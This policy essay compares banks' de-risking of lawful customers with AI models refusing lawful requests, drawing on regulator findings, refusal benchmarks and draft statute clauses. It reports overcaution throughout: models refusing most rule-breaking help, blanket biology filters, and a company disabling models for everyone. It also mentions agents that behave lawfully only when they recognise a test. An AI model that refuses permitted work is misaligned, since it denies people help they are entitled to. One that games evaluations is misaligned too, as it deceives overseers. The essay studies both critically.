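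Customers who do reach the ombudsman may find that the law supports the bank. In a recent case, the Financial Ombudsman Service held that HSBC had made "a legitimate commercial decision" to close an account and had not treated the customer unfairly. An ombudsman can object if a bank gave too little notice, ignored its own terms or discriminated unlawfully, but not merely because the bank no longer wants the customer's business.

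Appeals therefore do little to change a bank's policy. If the ombudsman had upheld 36 per cent of all 3,858 complaints, about 1,400 customers would have won, or one for every 300 relationships that banks ended over financial crime that year. This comparison is rough, because many of the complaints concerned other closures. In the worked example with a $3,000 review, the bank loses $500 on each customer it serves. If only one refused customer in 300 won an appeal, each win would have to cost the bank about $150,000 before serving the trade became the less expensive choice. The ombudsman usually awards hundreds of pounds for distress and inconvenience.

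### American rules against refusing by category

The OCC made the first American attempt at a general fair-access rule, one that forbids banks to refuse lawful customers by category or over matters such as their politics. It issued the rule on 14 January 2021, after politicians from Alaska complained that large banks would not finance Arctic oil. A bank with more than $100 billion in assets would have had to offer its services to everyone in its market on proportionally equal terms. It could have refused someone only for failing to meet quantitative, impartial risk standards it had set in advance, and it would have had to quantify and document the failure. The OCC shelved the rule two weeks later, under a new administration, and it never took effect.

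Such a rule would stop a bank from writing "no money transmitters" into its policy. The bank would have to set a standard, perhaps a maximum share of payments that it can't trace, and measure each transmitter against it. It would also have to produce the kind of calculation that de Koker and Casanovas complained banks rarely disclose. But a bank has little data on some of the risks that worry it most, such as the chance that an agent in Somalia will pay a militant, so it could invent a number or set a standard that no transmitter can meet. It is also unclear whether the OCC would have let a bank refuse a customer because compliance checks cost more than the account earned, which is a test of profit more than of risk.

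Florida wrote much of the OCC's idea into state law in 2023. Banks there must consider the risks particular to each customer. They can't refuse anyone over political opinions, religious beliefs or any factor that is not "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based", and the statute expressly applies that test to a customer's business sector. Banks must also attest each year that they comply, and since 2024 customers have been able to complain to the state's financial regulator. Tennessee's 2024 statute contains similar bans but applies to very large institutions. It also lets a customer who loses a service demand the specific reasons, which the bank must provide within 14 days.

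President Trump's executive order of August 2025 is narrower in one respect. As Mondaq quotes it, the order defines "politicized or unlawful debanking" as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". A bank that drops every Somali money transmitter because the checks cost too much seems to fall outside this definition, since its reason isn't political. The order states that banks should decide by individual, objective and risk-based analysis, but it directs regulators to look for the political cases.

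Regulators have since given banks some reasons to comply. The OCC now considers a bank's record on debanking when it reviews the bank's licence applications and rates how well the bank serves its local community. The Small Business Administration, which guarantees loans to small firms, wrote to more than 5,000 lenders telling them to offer to take back customers they had dropped for political reasons, and to report back by January 2026.

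In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule that removed reputation risk from bank supervision. Their examiners can no longer criticise or penalise a bank because a customer might damage its reputation. They also can't encourage banks to restrict services on political, social, cultural or religious grounds, or because they dislike a lawful business. The rule addresses a reason that banks near the Mexican border often gave GAO for closing accounts. But it restrains only examiners, so banks can still consider how the press and shareholders might react. An examiner who dislikes a bank serving a money transmitter can also still ask hard questions about AML controls.

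### What the OCC found at nine banks

The executive order also led to the most detailed official inquiry so far into why large American banks refuse people. The OCC examined policies in force between 2020 and September 2025 at the nine largest national banks it supervises, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank and Wells Fargo. OCC's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Releases Preliminary Findings* (2025) came out that December, and the full report followed on 14 October 2026. According to National Law Review, the OCC reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints, about 420,000 pages of bank documents and hundreds of individual decisions.

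The OCC found that all nine banks had restricted some lawful industries, either by refusing them or by sending them through extra reviews and approvals. The restricted businesses included:

- Arctic oil and gas
- coal mining and coal power
- firearms
- detention facilities
- tobacco and e-cigarettes
- digital assets

The banks also had broad reputation-risk policies that let staff refer customers for further review if they seemed controversial or attracted bad press. Some banks had devised scores to make these judgements look more rigorous, but the OCC couldn't establish that the scores measured anything useful.

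CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says* reports that WePay, a payment processor owned by JPMorgan, closed the accounts of several merchants who sold Trump merchandise. JPMorgan replied that WePay had fallen short of its expectations and no longer operates. *Feds accuse nine top banks of de-banking* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, quotes a letter in which TD Bank based a decision about a pandemic relief loan on an organisation's public statements about immigrants. Another bank declined to serve an educational organisation because the organisation endorsed only Democrats.

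The OCC acknowledged that Congress, shareholders, activists and state officials had pressed the banks over these industries, and that each bank tended to copy the others so as not to stand out. It also noted that banks made exceptions to keep lucrative relationships, while smaller businesses may have suffered more. Either fear of criticism or concern for profit would produce this pattern, because a large customer can pay for its own extra review.

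Banks often explained very little in account closure letters. They must keep suspicious activity reports secret, which limits the reasons they may give, but the OCC and other agencies clarified in September 2026 that banks can generally discuss the underlying transactions with the customer. The OCC concluded that secrecy alone didn't explain why the letters were so uninformative.

The evidence doesn't establish how common these practices were. The OCC admitted it could not calculate the full extent of debanking or its cost to customers, because it depended on the banks' own records and replies. It also warned that the number of examples from a bank does not indicate how often that bank engaged in such practices. Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026) adds that the OCC did not assert that the practices were necessarily unlawful. The OCC was carrying out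 an order from a president who says two of these banks rejected his business. The banks deny doing so on ideological grounds. Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator* reports that consumer advocates see little evidence of a widespread problem.

The British and American regulators reached opposite conclusions about politics, but their other findings overlap. The FCA looked for customers who had lost accounts because of their opinions and found none, while the OCC found a few. Most of the OCC's general findings concern policies towards industries, and the FCA also found that banks treated some industries as ineligible. Both found that banks used "reputation" loosely and kept poor records. The FCA couldn't see, for example, why someone with an old conviction for a non-violent offence would harm a bank's reputation.

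On the day the OCC published its report, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced that it would investigate whether these banks and others had broken consumer law. Legal 500's *CFPB Announces New Initiative Targeting Debanking Practices At Large Financial Institutions* (2026) lists the laws the Bureau may use. One forbids discrimination in lending, another requires firms to notify people when a credit report counts against them, and a third bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. None gives anyone a right to an account, and the first applies to credit, so a business that has lost an ordinary current account may get little from the investigation.

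### Whether banks can meet both duties

The American measures are poorly suited to the customers described earlier. The OCC's list of industries omits money transmitters, produce importers, charities working in war zones and small foreign banks. Banks dropped these customers mostly because of money laundering risk and the cost of checks, and the duties behind both remain in force. Florida's ban on judging customers by business sector comes closest to protecting them.

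Banks complain that the two sets of duties conflict. A bank that accepts a customer it distrusts may be penalized for weak AML controls, and one that refuses may now have to answer for debanking. JPMorgan responded to the OCC's report by blaming years of second-guessing by regulators for "a culture of caution across the banking industry". Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* describes banks as having to follow today's rules at the risk of suffering for it later. In July 2024, the Biden administration's Treasury warned members of Congress that state laws like Florida's could interfere with banks' efforts to keep out drug traffickers and terrorists.

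Supporters reply that objective criteria can satisfy both duties. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, has said that banks don't have to serve everybody but should judge each customer by objective, risk-based standards. FATF asks for much the same thing. This answer is convincing for political refusals. WePay didn't need to know what was printed on a merchant's hats to check the merchant for money laundering, and AML law gave TD Bank no reason to assess a borrower's views on immigrants.

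It is less convincing for a Somali money transmitter. Doing business with Somalia is a recognised risk factor under AML law, and a bank that gives it a lot of weight will refuse nearly every transmitter that sends money there. An examiner could see a ban on the category in what the bank calls an objective assessment of each customer, and the agencies have not yet told banks how to distinguish the two. The OCC found that few of the nine banks had set objective, measurable standards even after rewriting their policies. It is considering guidance on how to apply AML law to particular kinds of customer, which would help more than another general statement. FinCEN's proposal to limit enforcement might too.

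Banks may respond to such bans as they did after Florida passed its law. According to the OCC, state laws led many of the nine banks to drop their outright bans on industries in 2023 and 2024. The banks replaced them with "heightened" risk ratings and more thorough checks, and the OCC could not rule out that a customer's industry still strongly influenced their decisions. A customer who can pay for the checks is better off than under an outright ban. But in the worked example, raising the cost of a review from $2,000 to $3,000 made the bank refuse the whole trade.

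The OCC's new approach to licensing may have more effect, because it makes refusal expensive even if no customer complains. Suppose the same bank wants to buy a rival, and a delay in approval would cost it $50 million. If turning away the whole trade raises the chance of a delay by 2 percentage points, the refusals cost the bank an expected $1 million, or about $1,000 for each of the 990 lawful customers. The bank would lose less by serving them at a loss of $500 each. This incentive depends on the OCC counting refusals driven by AML costs against a bank, and its stated concern so far is with politicised or unlawful refusals.

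## Where the comparison between banks and AI holds and where it fails

No company has had to comply with a law-following AI mandate, so nobody can observe how companies would respond to one. But AI systems already refuse some lawful requests, and researchers can measure these refusals far more easily than wrongful bank account closures.

### Refusals in current models

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models would help people get round rules that don't deserve obedience. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests, each from an imaginary person who wanted to break a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, schools and clubs. In most requests, the person had a good case because the authority had no right to impose the rule or was applying it unfairly, the rule was unjust or absurd, or the person had a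 compelling reason for an exception. The remaining requests concerned fair rules and served as a control.

The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model classified the answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of them and nearly always agreed with its classifications of whether an answer had helped. When the person had a good case, the models failed to help in 14,650 of 19,430 answers, or 75.4 per cent. That includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but didn't help with the request. When the rule was fair, the models failed to help about 96 per cent of the time.

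Some of the requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as hacking, which would give a model a separate reason to refuse. When those requests were excluded, models still refused 59.6 per cent of the time. The share of answers that helped ranged from 7.7 per cent for one version of GPT-5.4 to 58 per cent for Grok 4. But Grok 4 also helped a third of the people who wanted to break fair rules, so its high rate partly reflected a general tendency to help people break rules, fair or not.

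The 75.4 per cent is not a rate of over-refusal, because some of the rules were laws, and a law-following agent would be right to refuse to help break even unjust laws. But breaking a club's dress code isn't illegal, and the models also refused most requests about rules made by landlords and housing associations. This suggests that current models treat the mere existence of a rule as a reason to refuse, which would be a poor starting point for an agent meant to follow only the law.

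Other tests use plainly harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models consistently refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the questions in XSTest, an older set of safe questions that contain alarming words. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused 15.2 to 45.2 per cent. Researchers design such questions to provoke refusals, so neither range indicates how often models refuse ordinary users.

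Refusals are much more common in some specialist work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about designing proteins by computer, repeating each five times. Each set of three requests asked for the same task with proteins of increasing biological risk. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent.

The models that refused most were not always the best at telling harmless requests from risky ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at telling them apart than earlier versions, and caught no more of the risky requests.

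### Biologists and security researchers

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with innocent questions, but it believed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the release by weeks or months.

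This is close to de-risking, because Anthropic restricted a large group of lawful users to stop a few dangerous ones it couldn't yet identify. But it lifted much of the restriction within about two months. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own tests. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

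Researchers have described what such filters do to their work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user describes relying on Codex, the company's coding agent, to work through the night before a deadline. Codex stopped and displayed a warning about biological research, then displayed it again when the user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who called his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering "one of frustration". These are individual complaints, and an outsider can't tell whether the filters were wrong.

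Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users this year because their activity looked suspiciously like weapons research, although the company did not know whether they meant any harm. A bank that closes an account on suspicion has the same uncertainty, and in both cases an innocent customer may lose service.

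### Verified access as a customer check

AI companies have begun to check who their users are, much as banks do. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as shifting from restricting what its models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. In April the company planned to extend its programme for security work to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

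OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three levels of access handle a request for code that exploits a published software flaw, which the user wants in order to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 may flag the conversation and suggest rephrasing, or it may decline to write the exploit but offer a tool that finds affected software. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit, but they still can't use this version to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A third version, for specialists who have passed stronger checks, will also try the exploit on a live system.

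Anthropic similarly offers Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, to vetted biologists and security teams, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. It also made the public version less restrictive, and expected this to cut cybersecurity interruptions for users of its coding tool by about 60 per cent per session. Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in software, but requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) still go to another model.

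These programmes resemble the risk-based approach. The company asks who the customer is and what the work is for, then adjusts its controls instead of refusing the whole profession. But the programmes can also shut out lawful people who don't fit the eligibility rules. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine researcher in Kenya could not have used it, however good their record. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company has since widened its programme for security teams to cover more models. Rejected applicants have no equivalent of the European right to a basic bank account.

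### Company caution and a government order

Most of these refusals come from company policy. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) from NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, attributes the slow public release of AI agents for biology to the policies of some AI companies. Anthropic cited the danger of catastrophic misuse, not a statute, as the reason for its biology filter. Worry about future lawsuits or regulation may have influenced such decisions, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. The evidence therefore shows how AI systems behave when their makers are cautious, but not what a mandate would cause.

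One episode in 2026 comes closer to that. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't mention.

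Anthropic disabled its top-tier models for all customers after a US order limited foreign access to them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes the company as saying it had to do so "to ensure compliance". Amazon's cloud business, which sold access to the models, said Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in all regions. The government later lifted the controls.

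Anthropic could screen the text of millions of requests, but it had no quick way to check the nationality of millions of users. In the inequality, k was very high for nationality, so the company refused everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. Such controls would let a company respond to a similar order by excluding only the people the order covers.

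This order shows that a legal restriction on some users of an AI model can lead a company to shut out every user. But it isn't a test of a statute about what agents may do, because it was a sudden order to one company about who could use two models. Anthropic's older models also remained available throughout.

### What AI companies share with banks

Like AML law, the four sample duties in the law-following AI proposal would punish companies for too little caution but not for too much. AI companies have a commercial reason to limit refusals, and Weidener and colleagues observe that they openly compete on claims of fewer false refusals. But competition mostly protects the kinds of request that many customers make. A company with millions of office workers as customers can still decide that serving virologists isn't worth the trouble, much as a bank with many salaried customers can do without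 money transmitters.

Banks and AI models can also both judge people by crude signs of risk, such as a bank customer's trade or country. Even a model that reads a whole request can rely on a sign just as crude. The model in the Cambridge workshop's example learned to use sex as a proxy for violence, and so refused a man what it would have granted a woman. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this could violate antidiscrimination law, especially where the law forbids unequal effects as well as deliberate discrimination. An examiner can often read about a bank's ban on a trade in a policy document, but a proxy that a model has learned isn't written down, so somebody has to look for it.

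The protein tests are weak evidence of crude sorting. Weidener and colleagues classified the reason given for each refusal, and 99.8 per cent of refusals from Claude models fell into the same category, a general appeal to safety policy. They think this suggests a few standard templates rather than reasoning about each case. That is plausible, but a filter that evaluates each request carefully could also return the same message every time.

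A third similarity is that a few companies supply everyone else. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects most AI agents to run on a few base models, because the leading ones perform so much better than the rest. Any quirk in a base model then passes to every agent that uses it. Kolt was writing about agents that draft and interpret laws, but a tendency to refuse would spread in the same way. If one of these models refuses to discuss withholding rent, a tenants' advice service, a law firm's research tool and a charity's helpline that all use it may refuse too, and a tenant who tries all three may think they have asked three different sources.

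A chain of businesses could make this worse, as chains of correspondent banks did. Suppose the developer can cut off the tenants' advice service if its users send too many suspicious requests. Because the service would lose everything if cut off, it may ban questions about withholding rent, even if the developer's model would have answered most of them. The tenants would then face restrictions from both companies, and might not know that the developer existed.

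For now, AI users have more choice than a small bank looking for a dollar account. The 19 models in the protein tests came from 13 companies, and a request that one model refused nearly every time might get an answer from another. But company policies differ more than laws do, so a mandate covering every supplier in a country would probably reduce the differences between them.

### What AI companies can do that banks can't

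Banks dropped whole categories of customers largely because reviewing each customer was expensive. An AI company has much less need to refuse by category, because a classifier can read a request for a tiny fraction of what an hour of a compliance officer's time costs. But the text of a request doesn't always show whether it is lawful. Penetration testing is legal with the owner's permission and usually a crime without it, yet a request for help may be worded identically in both cases. To tell them apart, the company has to check facts outside the conversation, which is slower and more expensive. Cheap review therefore helps most when the request itself shows that the act is illegal, such as an instruction to forge an invoice.

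AI companies can also measure refusals before they release a product. Weidener and colleagues sent 141 requests to 19 AI systems five times each and collected more than 13,000 answers. Nobody could test banks this way by sending the same money transmitter to 19 of them five times each. A tester can look for the workshop's proxy by submitting the same request twice and changing only the user's sex. Governments spent years arguing about whether banks were refusing lawful customers, but with a good set of test requests, a company could answer much of that question about an AI system before launch.

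Such tests have to be chosen carefully. A company that reported only its XSTest score would look nearly perfect, though its FalseReject score might be poor. The tests also have to cover the whole product. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that Claude Opus 5 declined 6.2 per cent of one hard set of harmless requests, and that a separate filter blocked another 17.4 per cent before the model could answer. A test of the model alone would have missed nearly three-quarters of the refusals.

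Another difference is that an AI system can help with part of a task. When Fable 5's filter blocks a biology question, a weaker model answers it. Half of the 18 leading models in the protein tests often gave cautious, incomplete help with the riskiest requests. Partial help is something like a bank account with a low transfer limit. It is better than nothing for someone who wants an explanation, but less useful in automated work, where each step depends on the one before. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step ends the whole process.

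A refused user can also rephrase the request, as OpenAI's own warning suggests. How much this helps depends on the model. When Weidener and colleagues changed the general instructions that came before each request, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Claude models they tested, and by between 27 and 87 points for the others. Rephrasing also helps criminals, and Anthropic says sophisticated ones already disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A company with a strong reason to fear penalties would therefore try to make its filters harder to evade, which would also make rephrasing less useful to honest users.

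As a last resort, users can turn to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files so that anyone can run it. Two such models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2, refused fewer than 1 per cent of the protein requests, but each also refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with plainly harmful tasks. If a mandate drove users towards open-weight models, some illegal requests would move to systems with almost no safeguards, much as some remittances moved from banks to cash couriers.

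The mandate might stop users from switching agents anyway, because the sample duties also cover people who knowingly use an agent that isn't law-following. A lawful user who left an over-cautious agent for a more helpful one could then break the law just by switching. By contrast, no banking law made it a crime for a Somali family to use a different money transmitter.

### How much law an agent would have to follow

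AML law mostly concerns whether money is connected to crime, whereas an AI agent doing office work may have to consider copyright, privacy, employment, tax and consumer law in one afternoon. Suppose the agent checks each lawful task against 50 laws and wrongly finds a violation in 1 per cent of checks. If the errors are independent, it will refuse about 40 per cent of lawful tasks, compared with 1 per cent if it checked against only one law. In practice, errors would tend to occur together, which would lower the figure, but a long task would also give the agent many more chances to err.

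Laws that are harmless because nobody enforces them strictly could become a nuisance. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they support, such as traffic laws, and that automated compliance could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. Kolt raises a more serious worry, that if AI systems punished every infraction, people could no longer resist an oppressive law, and someone who wanted to challenge a law in court might be penalized first. An agent that only declines to help does less harm than one that punishes, but the refusals that Pattison and colleagues measured suggest that it would give little help to people with good reasons to break a rule.

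A legislature can avoid much of the over-refusal by limiting the mandate to serious offences. The comparison with anti-money-laundering rules is closer when the mandate covers only a few laws. If it covers many, AI systems will probably refuse more lawful requests than the banking record suggests.

### The refusal decision for a single request

The inequality that described the bank's choice also works for an AI company, with requests in place of customers. In this invented example, the company earns a margin of 2 cents on each request, and one request in 1,000 is illegal. Each illegal request it fulfils has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a $100,000 penalty. An automated review costs a tenth of a cent and catches nine in ten illegal requests.

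| What the company does | Margin | Cost of review | Expected penalty | Result per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves everyone without review | $0.020 | $0 | $0.100 | −$0.080 |
| Reviews, then serves | $0.020 | $0.001 | $0.010 | +$0.009 |
| Reviews, then serves, with a $1 million penalty | $0.020 | $0.001 | $0.100 | −$0.081 |
| Refuses everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The company loses 8 cents per request without review and gains nearly 1 cent with it, so it reviews requests and fulfils the lawful ones. If the penalty is ten times larger, the company loses 8.1 cents per request even with review, so it does better by refusing them all. The review's cost and accuracy haven't changed, but the penalty is now 50 million times the margin.

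Because review is cheap, a legislature could get the penalty for an AI company badly wrong and still leave lawful users with a service. In this example, the company reviews and serves at any penalty between about $1,100 and $190,000, a range in which the highest penalty is about 170 times the lowest. In the banking example with a $2,000 review, the range ran from $4.4 million to $20 million, a factor of less than five. But a legislature could easily set the penalty for an AI company above $190,000, since the penalties that frightened banks ran to billions of dollars.

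The company may also make a separate decision about each kind of request. Suppose the review doesn't show whether a penetration tester has permission, so it catches only half of the illegal penetration-testing requests. With the original $100,000 penalty, the company would lose 3.1 cents on each of these requests, so it refuses them all, although 999 in 1,000 are lawful.

Verified access could help some of these users. Suppose a $50 identity check on each tester brings the share of illegal requests that get through back down to 1 in 10,000. For a professional who sends 10,000 requests, the check adds half a cent to the cost of each, leaving the company a profit of 0.4 cents per request. The company would lose money on anyone who sends fewer than about 5,600 requests. A large security firm would therefore get access, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software would not, unless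 somebody else paid for the check.

These results depend heavily on q, the chance of a penalty, which no company could estimate well under a new statute. If q were 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the gain in the second row of the table would become a small loss. The results depend just as much on the margin. With a $1 million penalty, an agent that earns $2 on a long task would still make about $1.90 on average, if nothing else changed. But a long task gives an agent more chances to break the law, so p and q would probably rise too.

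The table also sets r, the cost of refusing a lawful request, at zero. This may be less realistic for AI than for banking, because a refused user knows at once and can leave. If a subscriber is worth $100 to the company, and each refusal has more than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of driving the subscriber away, fulfilling the request is cheaper than refusing it, even with the $1 million penalty. The risk of losing subscribers discourages refusals only while subscribers can switch to a company that refuses less. If every competitor faces the same penalty and refuses the same requests, r falls back towards zero.

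## What a law-following AI statute would need to protect lawful requests

If a mandate covers every AI company, lawmakers can't rely on competition to discourage wrongful refusals, so the statute would have to do it. Each of the seven clauses below would either create consequences for wrongful refusals or make it safer for companies to help with lawful requests. No one appears to have proposed them together, and their wording was invented for this report. Where legal scholars have suggested part of a clause, their names appear beside it. The rest is inference from banking and copyright law.

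### A European duty to block, and not to block too much

European Union copyright law already combines two such duties. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, a video-sharing platform is liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, it makes best efforts to block works that copyright owners have identified. A large platform can do this only with automatic filters, and a filter that recognises a song can't easily tell a pirated copy from a parody. A platform that cared only about liability would block both. Article 17(7) therefore prohibits platforms' cooperation with copyright owners from keeping lawful uploads offline.

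Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike down the blocking duty as a threat to free expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court upheld the duty, but only because of the safeguards around it. The court noted that platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing material, but under Article 17(7) those efforts must not result in lawful uploads being blocked. It held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would violate freedom of expression. Governments also can't make platforms block material that platforms could identify as illegal only by making their own legal assessment, and users must have a quick complaints procedure with human review.

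German law presumes that certain small, non-commercial extracts are lawful when a user combines them with other material, including up to 15 seconds of video or 160 characters of text. Such extracts normally stay online until the platform has dealt with any complaint. User associations can also seek injunctions against platforms that repeatedly block lawful uses.

The directive is a good precedent for imposing both duties in one law, but it doesn't make them equally expensive to break. It sets no fine for blocking too much, and a film studio usually has better lawyers than someone whose joke was removed.

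### Liability for bad design

> A company violates this Act if it fails to take reasonable care to make its agent follow the covered laws, or if the agent's violations reveal a systemic failure. One violation does not by itself prove either. The fact that other companies refuse a type of request does not prove that refusing it is reasonable.

O'Keefe and colleagues provide the basis for this by aiming their sample duties at lawless agents rather than at every violation. FinCEN's proposed threshold for banks similarly distinguishes a failed compliance programme from a failure to catch a particular criminal.

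The four sample duties don't all fit the clause equally well. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rank them, but their wording suggests this order, starting with the duty that most rewards refusal:

| Duty | Why it rewards refusal |
|---|---|
| Deploying: strict liability | Care is no defence, so a deployer can protect itself only by having fewer illegal acts on its record |
| Developing: reasonable care | Good testing is a defence, but a developer can't know how much caution a court will expect |
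| Using: liability for knowing use | The user gains nothing from a refusal, but has a reason to avoid less cautious agents |
| Possessing: liability for knowing possession, with exceptions | Someone who only stores an agent has no requests to refuse |

The order of the middle two is debatable. The duty on users discourages people from leaving a company that refuses too much, though it doesn't make any company refuse. The clause would replace strict liability for deployers with the reasonable-care standard that already applies to developers.

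Even a standard of reasonable care can come to favour refusal. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe research finding that jurors judging negligence pay much more attention to how common a precaution is than to what it costs or how well it works. Language models show the same bias. If most companies refuse questions about withholding rent, a company that answers them may look careless. The last sentence of the clause is meant to prevent this.

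The workshop report also describes a proposal to call an AI system unreasonable if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for humans and AI systems in the same activity. This standard is useful because it judges a system on its record rather than on a single incident. But injuries would have to be counted per completed task, or an agent could improve its record by refusing work.

In the earlier example, a company facing a $1 million penalty lost 8.1 cents on each request it reviewed and served. If this clause cut the chance of a penalty for each missed violation from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the company would make 0.9 cents instead.

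Victims have good reason to object to a design standard. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent's lawless behaviour may be hard to detect and its effects hard to prove, especially if the agent is deceptive. Under a design standard, somebody must also show what went wrong inside the company.

A legislature can reduce this problem by separating punishment from compensation. It could penalize only bad design, let injured people recover their losses under ordinary law, and require an investigation after any violation that kills or seriously injures someone. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting people cancel an unfavorable contract that a lawless AI agent induced them to sign. Cancellation undoes the wrong and usually costs no more than the deal was worth, so it gives nobody a reason to refuse a whole class of customers.

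### A test that scores both errors

> An agent passes only if it refuses at least [x] per cent of unlawful requests and no more than [y] per cent of lawful ones. It must meet both limits in each listed field of work, with all its filters switched on.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a minimum test score for the most dangerous settings. That score would have to count wrongful refusals too, or companies would learn, as banks did, to worry about assisting illegal activity but not about turning away lawful requests.

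Suppose an agent receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are unlawful. It refuses 950 of those, but also 2 per cent of the lawful ones, or 19,980. About 95 per cent of its refusals are wrong. Its maker can still truthfully report a 95 per cent success rate, because that figure covers only the unlawful requests. The table compares this cautious agent with three others.

| Agent | Unlawful requests stopped | Lawful requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong | Share of all requests handled correctly |
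|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 950 | 19,980 | 95.5% | 98.0% |
| More precise | 930 | 999 | 51.8% | 99.9% |
| Refuses everything | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 99.9% |

The agent that refuses everything would score best if examiners looked only at unlawful requests. Nearly all requests are lawful, so if examiners used overall accuracy, the agent that refuses nothing would score slightly higher than the more precise one. The clause therefore needs two limits.

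The limit on wrongful refusals should be a share of lawful requests, not of refusals, because the share of refusals that are wrong can fall sharply without the agent improving. If one request in ten were unlawful, only 16 per cent of the cautious agent's refusals would be wrong, even with both of its error rates unchanged.

Someone also has to decide how many unlawful requests are worth stopping at the expense of lawful ones. The more precise AI agent serves 18,981 more lawful requests than the cautious one but lets through 20 more unlawful ones. That is easy to accept if the 20 requests are for fake restaurant reviews but hard if they are for nerve agents, so the limits should vary with the offence.

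Tests also need to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent refuses fewer than 1 in 1,000 lawful requests, an examiner has to send it about 3,000 and see no refusals.

Companies will train their agents to pass the examiner's tests. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully when it recognises a test and differently once supervision weakens. In the same way, an agent might answer an examiner's harmless questions but refuse similar ones from customers.

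Examiners can make this harder by keeping their questions secret, changing them often, and comparing the results with a sample of real conversations. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal testing before release and monitoring afterwards, including by independent third parties. The paper focuses mainly on unlawful conduct, but the same examiners could also count wrongful refusals. Real conversations contain private information, so examiners would need strict rules on what they may see and keep.

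Lawyers will also disagree about whether some test requests are lawful. Examiners can score only the requests that lawyers agree on. The test would then cover fewer requests, but a company would have little reason to dispute a low score.

### No refusal by category, and partial help first

> A company may not refuse a lawful request because of its subject, or because of the user's occupation, nationality or membership in another group, without assessing the request itself. The regulator may exempt a narrow subject from this rule for up to six months if misuse could kill many people. Before refusing, an agent must ask for any fact likely to settle whether the request is lawful, or offer to do the part of the task it lawfully can.

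After states such as Florida restricted refusals by category, many large banks switched to heavier checks. A ban on such refusals therefore needs a way to show whether the assessments are real. The test of both errors provides this by setting a limit for each field. An agent that assessed every question from virologists and refused them all would fail in virology.

The clause would push a company to find out more about a request instead of refusing all requests on the same subject. For penetration testing, the agent would have to ask for the system owner's written authorisation, or the company would have to pay for identity checks. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law sometimes requires human agents to seek clarification from the person they work for, which they treat as a possible model for AI. Criminals can forge an authorisation, but doing so takes effort and leaves evidence.

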